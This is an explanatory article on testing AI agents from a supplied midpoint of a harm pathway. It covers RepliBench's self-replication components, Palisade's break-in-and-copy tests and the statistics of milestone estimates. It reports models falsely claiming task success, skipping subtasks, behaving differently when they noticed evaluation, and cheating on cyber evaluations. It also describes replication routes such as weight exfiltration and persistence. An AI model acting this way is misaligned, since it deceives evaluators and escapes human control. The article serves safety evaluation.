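# Testing the late steps of an AI harm pathway from a supplied starting point

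## What does it mean to start an agent partway along a harm pathway?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these evaluations, often shortly before a model's release, and the results inform decisions about safeguards. Many now test agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the software executes it, and the model reads the output and writes the next command, until it finishes the task or uses up its budget.

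Serious harm usually takes more than one action. Evaluators therefore start from a threat model, which describes who might cause a particular harm and how. They write the route to that harm as an ordered series of steps, called the harm pathway. In a cyberattack, for example, the attacker might gain access to a network, steal passwords, move to better-protected machines and then shut down a system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, says threat models should be realistic enough for a developer to work out which capabilities to measure.

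The most direct test of a pathway is an end-to-end run, in which the agent starts at the first step and has to complete every step itself. Evaluators can also split the pathway into component tasks and test each one separately. AISI's *RepliBench*, a benchmark for autonomous replication, consists of such tasks. Good scores on component tasks do not guarantee a good score on the whole pathway. The evaluation firm Irregular built *CyScenarioBench* around full scenarios because models commonly do well on single tasks, such as code generation or network analysis, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

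An evaluator starts an agent partway along a harm pathway by setting up the situation that the early steps would have produced, putting the agent into it, and measuring how far the agent gets. This prepared situation is called a supplied start. For example, an agent might start with an ordinary employee's login at a simulated company and have to reach the payroll database. The test can cover one step or all of the remaining steps in a row. A supplied start is made up of artifacts, such as the login, which earlier steps leave behind and later steps can use.

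Where a pathway begins is partly convention. AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) describes them as tests of end-to-end attacks, and says that each chain of steps begins at initial network access. So a run can be end-to-end within the range but skip a real attacker's first task of getting into the network.

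### Capability and propensity

Capability is whether an agent can complete a step when it tries, while propensity is whether it would take the step unprompted or agree to take it if asked. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that, when testing the Anthropic model in April 2026, the testers explicitly directed it to attack and gave it network access. Success under those conditions is evidence that the model can carry out an attack, but not that it would do so on its own initiative.

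Refusals make the distinction harder to draw, because a model that declines a task fails it even if it could have completed it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, occasionally refused some of AISI's shorter cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Retrying is a form of elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. Other forms include better prompts, better tools and larger budgets.

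These tests measure capability, which matters most in what Shah and colleagues call an inability safety case, the argument that a system is safe because it cannot do what the harm requires. A failed test supports that argument only if the agent failed because of the model's limits, not because of how the evaluator set up the test.

### Why evaluators skip the early steps

An agent that fails an early step never attempts the later ones. This can happen in Cooling Tower, one of AISI's ranges. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and the agent has to deal with both ordinary IT systems and operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

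In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT sections. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. That seems right, because an attempt that ends in the IT sections provides no evidence about how the model would handle the industrial steps after them. Mythos Preview was not generally poor at IT, since in the same round of tests it became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated takeover of a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

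A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. The newer checkpoint could therefore do the industrial steps at least some of the time, but it remains unknown whether the April version could have done them if it had got that far. An evaluator could have found out in April by using a supplied start, placing the model directly inside the industrial part of the network.

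Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) provides later evidence from outside AISI. It reports that models met all eight objectives that the consultancy Booz Allen had defined on an isolated stand-in for a factory's control network. In the last test, a model found a robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. This is a trade-press account of a firm's own lab test and gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that frontier models can do this but provides little evidence of how reliably.

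It may be unclear why an agent stopped, even when it is clear where. AISI pointed out that the trajectories of models that stalled partway through The Last Ones are not enough to determine whether the models lacked the skill for a particular step or could not keep planning over a long run. Starting a new run at the step where the agent stalled would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent then completes the step, it probably had the skill and stalled for some other reason.

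Full runs also cost more. AISI put a range run of 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. The same model cost $15.17 per task on a group of shorter tasks that it solved every time. A government institute can easily afford either sum, but full runs become expensive when they have to be repeated many times. The Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab found in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), its own set of simulated networks, that results varied a great deal from run to run and that agents struggled with long chains of steps after the initial break-in. An evaluator therefore needs many attempts at the late steps, which few full runs reach. If one full run in twenty got to the last step, twenty attempts at that step would take about 400 full runs, or $34,000 at AISI's price, while a supplied start would require only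 twenty short runs. Ghanem (2025) also says in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute often has only a short window with a model before its release, which limits the time for repeated runs.

Some early steps are also illegal or unsafe to run for real, such as tricking an actual employee into giving up a password or opening a bank account under a false identity. An evaluator can simulate such a step, which makes the test less realistic, or assume that it has succeeded. AISI's ranges assume that the agent already has initial access, but Ghanem gave a reason other than legality when an audience member asked about it. He said there are many ways to get in, and the institute wants to learn what an agent can do once it is inside.

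### Assumed breach and the leg-up

Human security testers have worked like this for years. *Assumed Breach 101* (Lang, 2023) describes assumed-breach assessments, in which testers play an attacker who already has access to the internal network, perhaps by deceiving an employee, stealing a device or being an insider. The security firm SpecterOps begins every such engagement with that access because, according to its *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), getting in can take up much of an engagement, and detection and response matter most after the break-in.

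European financial regulators have a more formal version, in which help can also arrive midway through a test. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), certain financial firms have testers attack their live systems for at least twelve weeks. Testers who cannot reach the next stage may receive a "leg-up", information or access that lets them continue. In the guidance for the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU* (2025) framework, testers write down in advance when and how they will receive leg-ups if they cannot reach a milestone, a checkpoint that marks the completion of a step.

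Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, gives the most detailed rules in its *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023). It permits leg-ups that save time or resources, or that make up for ethical limits real attackers ignore. For example, if the testers have extracted a scrambled password and failed to crack it, the firm may give them the plain password, but only if it judges that an attacker with enough time could have cracked it. Norges Bank prefers giving information to giving access, because information helps the testers less. It forbids handing over the final target, and it forbids switching off security controls, because the test would then no longer reflect the firm's real defences. Every leg-up has to appear in the final report.

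AI evaluators can borrow most of this, especially the record-keeping, but the justification applies less well to them. A bank runs its test to learn about its defences, and whoever grants the leg-up assumes that a real attacker would eventually have reached the same point. An AI evaluation instead measures the attacker. Giving an agent a password doesn't show that it could have obtained one, and the form of the help can itself change the score.

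### What an evaluator can supply

The artifacts in a supplied start fall into five kinds: access, resources, executable tools, knowledge and history. An evaluator can reproduce some of them exactly, regardless of who would have made them in a real run, but can only guess at others.

Access means accounts, passwords and footholds on machines. Supplied access closely resembles access an attacker has gained, since a password is the same string whoever found it, but the two can differ in quality. Norges Bank describes testers whose own foothold can carry only a little traffic without raising alarms, which slows all their later work. A second connection supplied by the firm removes that limit. Norges Bank also warns that an account created for the test may have unusual characteristics, and that defenders may then watch it more or less closely than a normal employee's account.

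Resources are money, machines and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Money is interchangeable, and a copy of a weights file is identical to the original. A blank machine is also the same for every agent, but an agent that has worked on a machine for some hours will have installed software and changed settings to suit the way it works.

It matters a great deal who wrote an executable tool. Two scripts for the same job can differ in the inputs they expect, the errors they handle and what they print when something breaks. An agent that wrote its own script during an earlier step has probably also tested it on the system in question. An evaluator's script may well be better engineered, but the agent may still use it badly because it has to work out what the script does.

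The knowledge given to an agent can consist of facts or judgements. Anyone can pass on a fact, such as an address or a software version, without loss, and most of Norges Bank's information leg-ups are of this kind. A plan or a set of notes also reflects its author's judgement about what to include. Evaluators differ in how much they give the agent. In the Booz Allen test, according to Help Net Security, the operators supplied only the boundaries of the subnets (the sections into which the network was split), and the models drew up their own attack plans from that.

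History is the workspace as earlier work left it, with its files and half-finished attempts, or a transcript of the commands so far and their results. It depends more on its producer than anything else on the list does, because it records one agent's particular choices. Other agents can still use it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one AI model take advantage of progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. This was an incidental observation, with no comparison to a model continuing its own work. How much is lost when an agent starts from another's history remains an open question.

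### The missing script

A harmless example shows how this can distort a test. Suppose a pathway requires an agent to obtain an account on a server and then keep a small web service running there for a week. An evaluator who wants to test the second step creates an account, gives the agent the password and starts timing the week. The account's directory is empty.

Suppose instead that the agent did the first step itself. The provider was slow to set up the account, so while waiting the agent wrote a short script that tried to reach the server every minute and logged the result. The script had nothing to do with the second step, but it is still there when that step begins, and with a few extra lines it can restart the web service whenever the service stops responding. The log may also show that the server reboots every night, which is useful to know before the web service's first night running.

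The agent in the clean account could write the same script, but it might not, or it might do so only after the first overnight crash, when it has already failed. The evaluator would then record a failure at step two for an agent that would have passed if it had reached that step on its own. The script is a self-made aid, something the agent produced during the task and could reuse later, and the evaluator unintentionally removed it by using a clean account. The script would have survived an own-state start, in which the evaluator saves the state of the server and the agent's files after the agent's own first step and begins the test from there.

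A supplied start can also make the later steps easier than they would be if the agent had done the first step itself. Its own first step might leave it with a cluttered directory, a mistaken note about the server and half its budget gone. Which effect is larger probably varies from task to task. For a developer who wants to argue inability, a start that strips out the agent's own tools is the more serious error, because it can make a dangerous system look safe, whereas a start that is too generous leads to unnecessary precautions.

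## How does RepliBench test autonomous replication in parts?

Autonomous replication is a harm pathway in which an AI system makes copies of itself that go on to make further copies across the internet, outside human control. AISI thinks the result could range from an annoyance, like a particularly bad spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and could be especially hard to reverse. By the time AISI published RepliBench in 2025, other researchers had tested parts of this pathway, such as copying model weights from one machine to another. AISI wanted RepliBench to cover a much wider range of what an agent would need. It still tests each part separately, so a task from late in the pathway has to begin from a supplied starting point.

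### From a fault tree to twenty task families

AISI chose the parts by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how something like an aircraft could fail. Engineers put the failure at the top of a diagram and ask what would have to happen for it to occur. The diagram shows whether several causes must all occur or any one of them is enough. The engineers then ask the same question about each cause until they reach events simple enough to analyse directly.

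In AISI's version the top of the tree is successful replication, and the lowest points are evaluations. Just below the top are four capabilities, all of which AISI considers necessary:

- Obtaining weights: the agent gets its own weights out of the controlled environment that holds them.
- Obtaining resources: it acquires money or compute, meaning machines that can run new copies.
- Replicating onto compute: it gets a copy of itself running on a new system.
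- Persistence: it keeps its access to those machines and stays out of human control for an extended period.

AISI further divided these into 20 task families, or groups of related tasks. Its post gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the main text and 86 in a figure caption, without explaining the difference.

A tree like this shows which capabilities an agent needs, but not the order in which it would use them or what it would keep from one step for use in the next. In a real attempt, an agent needs a machine and a set of weights before it can start a copy of itself. An evaluator who tests that step alone has to supply both, and the agent lacks any notes or scripts it would have made while getting them.

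### What the tasks supply

AISI's post describes five of the 20 families, each in a sentence or two. The table separates what those descriptions mention from what the agent probably also received. The last column is inferred from the short descriptions.

| Task family | What the agent has to do | Starting conditions in the description | Probably supplied too (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Signup | Open an account with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers | Simulated email and text-message verification | An email inbox, a phone number and perhaps a means of payment |
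| Weight Exfiltration | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | A set of weights and a server to receive them | A foothold on the system that holds the weights, and access to the receiving server |
| Pass KYC Check | Produce a selfie and a matching fake ID that satisfy a "Know Your Customer" check, which financial firms use to verify identity | A simple checking system | An account application that has already reached the identity check |
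| Recursive Replication | Get working copies of itself running on several machines, with each copy able to do the same task | A network of machines | Logins for the machines, a set of weights and perhaps the script that runs the agent |
| Command & Control | Set up a system for directing many machines remotely | A network of machines and a fixed specification | Logins with enough authority to install software |

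Pass KYC Check seems to supply the least. The agent is mainly given an application that has reached the right stage, and has to make the fake documents itself. AWS Signup supplies more than it may appear to, because it includes a phone number that can receive verification messages. An agent would otherwise have to obtain one, which may require money or an identity.

The tree doesn't show the order in which an agent would carry out the steps, as Weight Exfiltration illustrates. Outside a test, the agent would have to rent or take over a server before it could send the weights there, even though obtaining weights sounds like the start of the pathway. The evaluator's server is probably a fair substitute if it only has to store files, but a poorer one if the agent would otherwise have set the server up to receive the weights in a particular way.

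Recursive Replication probably starts from the end products of two other branches of the tree, the weights and the machines. Users of closed models send requests through an interface, called an API, to a model running on the developer's computers, and never receive the weights. AISI generally has the same kind of access to the models it tests, so an agent built on a closed model presumably had to deploy some other model's weights and treat the result as its copy. That would still test whether the agent can get a model running on a new machine, but not whether it can handle its own weights, which may be much larger or need different software.

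The fixed specification in Command & Control reflects someone else's judgement. An agent that had reached this stage by itself would have chosen its own design, probably one that suited its machines and the scripts it had already written. Receiving a finished design saves the agent that work and may prevent a bad choice. But the agent then has to follow that design, and if the scoring tracks the specification closely, a different design that would have worked in practice could count as a failure. It is unclear from the description which effect is larger.

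AISI ran these tests in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from real systems, and simulated services such as payment processors and cloud providers where it could. This avoided opening fraudulent accounts with real companies. An important drawback was that the setup gave the models a chance to notice they were being tested.

### What a failure or a success implies

AISI tested components partly to provide evidence for arguments that a model can't replicate autonomously. Based on its own breakdown of the pathway, AISI claims that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It does not claim the reverse, so a model that passes every component task may still be unable to replicate end to end.

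The phrase "can't perform all these tasks" is ambiguous. If it means that a model fails every task, the claim is safe but of little use, since 2025 models already passed many of them. More plausibly, it means that a model fails at least one. The claim then holds only if every task is necessary for autonomous replication, which is doubtful for some of them.

AISI treats failure on the KYC check as a significant barrier to using the traditional financial system without human help. But the same models handled cryptocurrency transactions well, and an agent that could pay for machines in cryptocurrency might never need a bank account. A bank account is one of several routes to resources, and an agent needs only one that works. Failing to start a copy on any new machine would be much stronger evidence that an agent can't replicate, because replication requires that step.

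A developer who bases an inability argument on a failed task therefore has to show that the agent has no way around that task. AISI allows for a workaround by saying "likely" and by limiting its claim to its own breakdown. It is also unclear whether failing the task shows inability in an agent that would have arrived with its own tools.

Success on the components guarantees little about real-world replication, for several reasons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a later summary of its testing, says that an AI system replicating in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected, and that the RepliBench tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not mean a model would try to replicate spontaneously, which is a matter of propensity.

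### The 2025 scores and the trend after them

AISI ran seven frontier models on RepliBench for its 2025 post and found that none could yet perform all the components. The best model scored above 50% pass@10 on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families.

Pass@10 is the probability of at least one success in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. An agent that fails 93% of its attempts at a task therefore still has a pass@10 of about 52%.

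This leniency suits an argument that a model lacks a capability, because ten failures are better evidence of that than one, and an agent loose on the internet could often try again. It is less suitable for steps such as stealing weights, where a single failed attempt might alert the people guarding them. A pass@10 above 50% also isn't enough to establish AISI's claim that the latest models could "reliably succeed" at many of the core subtasks.

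The models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate compute providers' websites and choose suitably sized machines. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI named three main weaknesses: passing KYC checks, setting up robust and persistent agent deployments from scratch, and getting weights past the more realistic defences.

The models failed the KYC task family completely, often because they tried to draw an ID card with simple graphics code and the result was far too crude. Image generation had improved between the tests and publication, so AISI expected later models to score much better. A single new tool can remove this kind of failure even if the agent gets no better at planning or writing code.

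In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two frontier models had exceeded 60% on them. AISI generally averages the success rate over ten attempts at each task, so these figures aren't comparable with the pass@10 scores. For a single task, a 60% chance of success per attempt would make pass@10 almost 100%. The average also covers only some of the capabilities needed for self-replication, and it can rise sharply while models still lack an essential one.

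Scores from the third quarter of 2025 suggest that the remaining difficulty lay in the later steps. The five top-scoring models did best at obtaining compute and money, which AISI places early in the process, and struggled to replicate onto compute and maintain access to it. AISI had reported much the same pattern in its original post, and it judged that models were still unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions.

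The simplest explanation is that the later tasks are harder, since more can go wrong in keeping a system running on several machines than in filling in a form on a cloud provider's website. The five published examples suggest that these are also the tasks where the evaluator supplies the most and where an agent's own earlier work would have helped it most. An agent that had rented and configured the machines itself might already have a working setup script and some idea of what tends to break on them. An agent has neither when it must set up a deployment "from scratch", which AISI listed among the weak points.

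RepliBench can't separate these explanations, because no agent in it carries anything from one family to another. AISI also acknowledges in the trends report's appendix that its results may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune the models (train them further for the task), does not give them the largest possible budgets, and does not always build agent software suited to the test. These limits apply to early and late tasks alike, so they don't explain the pattern by themselves.

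### Tasks the models avoided

Some low scores had a different cause, which AISI calls subtle task avoidance. It found that models sometimes claimed to have completed a task without taking any action. Others identified their environment as simulated and then refused to continue, or skipped a key subtask that seemed ethically dubious. AISI also saw models submit incomplete solutions or end their runs early despite instructions not to.

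Only some of this behaviour hides a capability. A model that refuses because it has noticed a simulation would not have that reason to refuse in a real attempt, so its score may well be too low. The same is true if a model skips subtasks out of a reluctance that further training could remove. A false claim of success is harder to interpret. The model may have been able to do the work, or it may be a poor judge of its own progress, in which case it would probably also fail outside the test. Early stopping could also reflect a real weakness on long tasks, although software that prompts the agent to continue might fix it.

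Repeated attempts help in some of these cases. Suppose a model can always complete a task when it tries, but avoids it in half its runs. Its average success rate is 50%, which makes it look only moderately capable, while its pass@10 is 99.9%. But if it recognises the simulation every time and always refuses, both scores are zero however many attempts it gets. Evaluators then have to read the transcripts to find out why it failed.

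AISI has also looked for sandbagging, a more worrying version of the problem in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. It ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and reports that no model reasoned openly about intending to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. AISI accepts that its monitor could miss sandbagging that a model never puts into words. The evidence therefore supports ordinary avoidance as a cause of some low scores but doesn't show that any model was strategically hiding its abilities. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI found that all five models in a set of cyber evaluations cheated.

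### Longer chains since RepliBench

AISI's post listed end-to-end evaluations in realistic security environments as future work. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a US research lab, published a test that combined several of the steps. Agents had to break into another computer and leave a working copy of a model running there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports a success rate of around 5% for Claude Opus 4, a model from a year earlier.

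That is a large change in an area where the models of 2025 were weak, so RepliBench's scores for replicating onto compute should not be taken to describe current systems. But Palisade's test was easier than a real attempt. As The Decoder explains, the target computers had weak defences and the agents were told which machines to attack.

Palisade also supplied one of the most important artifacts, the model weights. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, explains that the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because their own weights are not publicly available. The test therefore skipped the first capability in AISI's tree for these agents. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for putting a supplied model onto a weakly defended machine. Opus did not try to get its own weights out of Anthropic, and in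 2025 AISI found that models still struggled to get weights past the more realistic defences.

The substitution also affects any further copying, which depends on Qwen's abilities because the model running on the new machine after Opus succeeds is a Qwen model. Palisade's Qwen agents, which copied their own weights, did worse than Opus. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 33%. In one run, copies of Qwen3.6-27B kept spreading from machine to machine until, according to Min, the researchers stopped the experiment after three stages. Supplying the weights is much less artificial with Qwen, because anyone can download them.

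How realistic the supplied starting point is also depends on who is behind the attack. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about cybercriminals using AI agents than about AI systems getting out of control on their own. A criminal could give an agent a downloaded model and a list of targets, much as Palisade did, so the supplied start is fairly realistic for that threat. For an AI system escaping from its developer, the same start leaves out a step that may be very difficult.

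Comparing success rates between replication tests is risky for the same reason. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes an older experiment at Fudan University in China, in which a model from Meta made working copies of itself in 50% of ten trials and one from Alibaba did so in 90%. Both models are far weaker than GPT-5.4, which managed 33% in Palisade's test. The Fudan models were given the software tools they needed and, on BGR's account, did not have to break into another computer first. Their higher scores reflect an easier pathway, or at least a shorter one. The percentages alone also don't show whether GPT-5.4 lacked a skill that Opus 4.6 had, or avoided part of the task in one of the ways AISI had seen.

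A newer result from Anthropic is relevant to AISI's caution about components. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested replication on cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (individual weights) could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, and models stronger than it completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that in one of these tests, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

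Five trials is a small number, and Anthropic had made the task easier by removing some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Saxton reports that the researchers treat the results as an upper bound and say they do not yet have a full rogue replicator. The result for the smaller models is more useful here, because they had much of what a component benchmark would test and still could not reliably replicate. AISI allowed for this gap when it declined to treat success on every component as proof. Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon, since small models would match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

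## What does a success rate from a supplied start estimate?

AISI reported RepliBench's component scores separately. Other evaluators multiply the success rates for the individual steps to estimate how often an agent would get through a whole pathway. Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Mary Phuong proposed this in 2024 as the milestone method, for tasks that agents almost never finish. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the agent at the beginning of each one as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the resulting rates. For a pathway of *n* steps, the calculation is:

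P(finish) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step *n* | steps 1 to *n* − 1)

The vertical bar means "given that". If an agent completes step one in 50% of its runs and completes step two in 30% of the runs that get that far, it completes both steps in 15% of its runs.

The product is exact as long as the agent can only finish by completing every step in the listed order. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) treats this condition as the method's central assumption. If the agent can skip or work around a step, the product is too low because it leaves out some successful runs. RepliBench's identity check could cause this error, because an agent that pays in cryptocurrency might never need to pass it.

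### The average inside each later rate

Even when the order really is fixed, the evaluator still needs the right rate for each later step. P(step 2 | step 1) covers all the runs in which the agent completed step one, and those runs end in different states. A state here means everything that could affect what happens next, including the files on the machine, the agent's tools and notes, the transcript so far and the unspent budget. If *s* stands for one such state, then:

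P(step 2 | step 1) = the sum, over every state *s*, of P(*s* | step 1) × P(step 2 | *s*)

The true later-step rate is therefore an average over states, weighted by how often the agent arrives in each one. Testing from a supplied start measures P(step 2 | *s*) for one state that the evaluator chose.

The two rates are equal if the state makes no difference to step two. That may be close to true for a step that requires only a password, but it is a much worse assumption for one that depends on scripts or notes. The rates are also equal if the evaluator happens to choose a state whose success rate equals the average.

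The earlier web service example shows how much they can differ. There, an agent waiting for a server account wrote a small monitoring script, which later helped it keep the service running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets the account in 50% of runs, and that it has a useful script in 40% of those runs. It then keeps the service running 60% of the time with the script and 10% of the time without it.

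The true rate for step two is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, so the agent completes the full path in 15% of runs. An evaluator who tests step two from a clean account, or from an account containing an expert's equally good script, gets a different answer:

| Starting point for step two (invented numbers) | Step-two rate | Estimate for the full path | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states the agent actually reaches | 30% | 15% | None |
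| A bare account | 10% | 5% | Three times too low |
| An account with an expert's script | 60% | 30% | Twice too high |

The bare account is a plausible choice of start. Most runs that complete step one (60%) end without a script, so an evaluator who copied the most common outcome from a few of those runs would choose this start. But its success rate is only a third of the true rate. No single start in the example can give the true rate, because every state has a success rate of either 10% or 60%.

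More trials don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the evaluator's choice of start. A thousand attempts from the bare account would give a very precise estimate of 10% for that start, but the confidence interval would reflect only chance variation between trials.

The error also grows with the number of steps. Of every 100 runs that complete step one, 40 have the script and 24 of those pass step two, while 60 lack it and only 6 of those pass. So 80% of the runs that reach step three have the script, up from 40% at the start of step two. The bare account becomes less representative with each step because runs with the script are more likely to continue. If step three has the same success rates as step two, the true full-path rate is 7.5%. Testing both later steps from bare accounts would give 0.5%, a fifteenth of the true rate, while testing both with the expert's script would give 18%,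 or 2.4 times the true rate.

Runs can also differ in ways that aren't saved in any file. For example, an agent might choose a good plan in its first few commands and benefit from it for the rest of the run. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a statistical analysis of milestone testing, gives an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds. If the factor is favourable 10% of the time, each of two steps tested from a fresh start succeeds 10% of the time, and the product is 1%. But the same campaigns succeed at both steps, so the true rate is 10%. Real agents are unlikely to be so consistent, but any tendency for the same campaigns to succeed at both steps makes the product of separately measured rates too low.

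### Why evaluators split the task anyway

Evaluators accept these risks because full runs provide very little information about rare successes. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent completes each one in 1 of 20 attempts, whatever state it starts from. It then completes both steps in an average of 1 of 400 full runs. An evaluator who does 100 full runs has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. About 95 of those runs will fail at step one, so they provide no evidence about step two.

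The evaluator could instead run 100 trials of each step. This takes roughly the same effort as full runs, since each trial covers only part of the task, and should produce about five successes at each step. The true success rate for the whole task is 0.25%. The estimate's standard deviation (its typical distance from the truth) is about 0.5 percentage points with full runs and about 0.16 with split runs. Splitting therefore reduces the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, by a factor of about 9.5.

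Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting never increases the variance if each milestone gets as many trials as the full task would have had. Write *p* for the full-task rate and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the milestone rates, whose product is *p*. Their proof comes down to the inequality

(1/*p*₁ − 1) + (1/*p*₂ − 1) + … ≤ 1/*p* − 1

In the example, the left side is 19 + 19 = 38 and the right side is 399. The proof uses a variance formula that omits some small terms, but the conclusion still holds when they are included. The gain is largest when success is rare, because 1/*p* is then very large.

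When success is fairly common, splitting can make the estimate worse. In the web-service example, 100 full runs would give an estimate of around 15%, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. Splitting the task and starting step two from a bare account would reduce the standard deviation to 1.6 points, but the estimate would centre on 5%. An evaluator who can do 100 full runs should use them here. Cases are more difficult when the success rate is so low that no full run succeeds, because the evaluator then has no direct measurement against which to check the split estimate.

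The proof also assumes that each milestone has a single fixed success rate, and that the estimates for different milestones are independent. A supplied start satisfies this because every trial begins in the same state, although its rate may be the wrong one. Own-state starts add another source of error when the evaluator has only a few saved states. Suppose only seven runs in the web-service example complete step one. There is about a 16% chance that at most one of them left a script. In that case, every later trial would begin from states with an average step-two rate of 17% or lower, against a true 30%, and repeating trials from the same seven states would not correct the error.

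### Subset simulation

Structural engineers faced a similar problem long before anyone tested AI agents. They need to know how likely a bridge or tall building is to fail, but they design these structures so that failure is very rare, so simulating random conditions and counting failures takes too much computation. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, calculates that estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a typical error of 10% would take a million simulations, each of which may require a slow structural analysis.

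Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed subset simulation to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. Like the milestone method, it expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. Zuev illustrates this with coin flips. Getting *m* heads in a row is unlikely if *m* is large, but the chance that the next flip is heads is always one half, given that all the flips so far were heads.

For a building, the engineer might want the probability that an earthquake moves the roof by more than some critical distance. The procedure is roughly as follows:

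1. Simulate 1,000 random earthquakes and find the 100 that move the roof furthest. The smallest movement among them becomes the first threshold, which an earthquake exceeds about 10% of the time.
2. Make small random changes to those 100 earthquakes to produce more cases, and keep a changed case only if it still exceeds the threshold.
3. Use the most severe 10% of this new set to define a higher threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches the critical distance.
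4. Multiply the probabilities from all the stages. Four stages at 10% each give 1 in 10,000.

The source of the cases in each later stage is what matters for agent testing. The engineer starts each new stage with cases that passed the previous one, rather than designing one representative severe earthquake and running it repeatedly. The rule for changing those cases keeps the whole set in the right proportions. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) states the same requirement formally by defining each stage's probability as an average over the original distribution of cases, restricted to those that passed the stage before. This is the average over states that the product formula needs, and the paper notes that sampling from the restricted distribution is generally not trivial.

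The general idea is older than its use in structural engineering. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces it to multilevel splitting, a technique for simulating rare events in systems that move randomly between states.

Højmark and colleagues point out that the milestone method closely resembles subset simulation but differs from it in some ways. The evaluator can start every trial of a later milestone from a golden solution, a human-written correct solution to the earlier steps, as Phuong's team did. Every trial then begins from the same point, which the agent might rarely or never reach by itself. Alternatively, the evaluator can start each trial from a state picked at random from the agent's own successful runs. This is much closer to subset simulation, except that it produces no states beyond those already saved. An engineer can slightly alter a simulated earthquake and run it again,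 but it is much harder to slightly alter an agent's saved workspace and be confident that the agent could have produced the result.

Researchers have begun to apply rare-event methods to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a form of multilevel splitting on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This method returned an estimate of zero less often for behaviours too rare to measure accurately by ordinary sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

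### Højmark and colleagues' ten tasks

In 2024 Højmark and colleagues tested whether milestone estimates agree with full runs. They also tested expert best-of-N scoring, a second technique from Phuong's team. They used ten short tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The agent had to run Python code, use a terminal, and solve logic and mathematics problems. In one task it followed a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the milestone method. They tested two models that are now old. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo attempted four.

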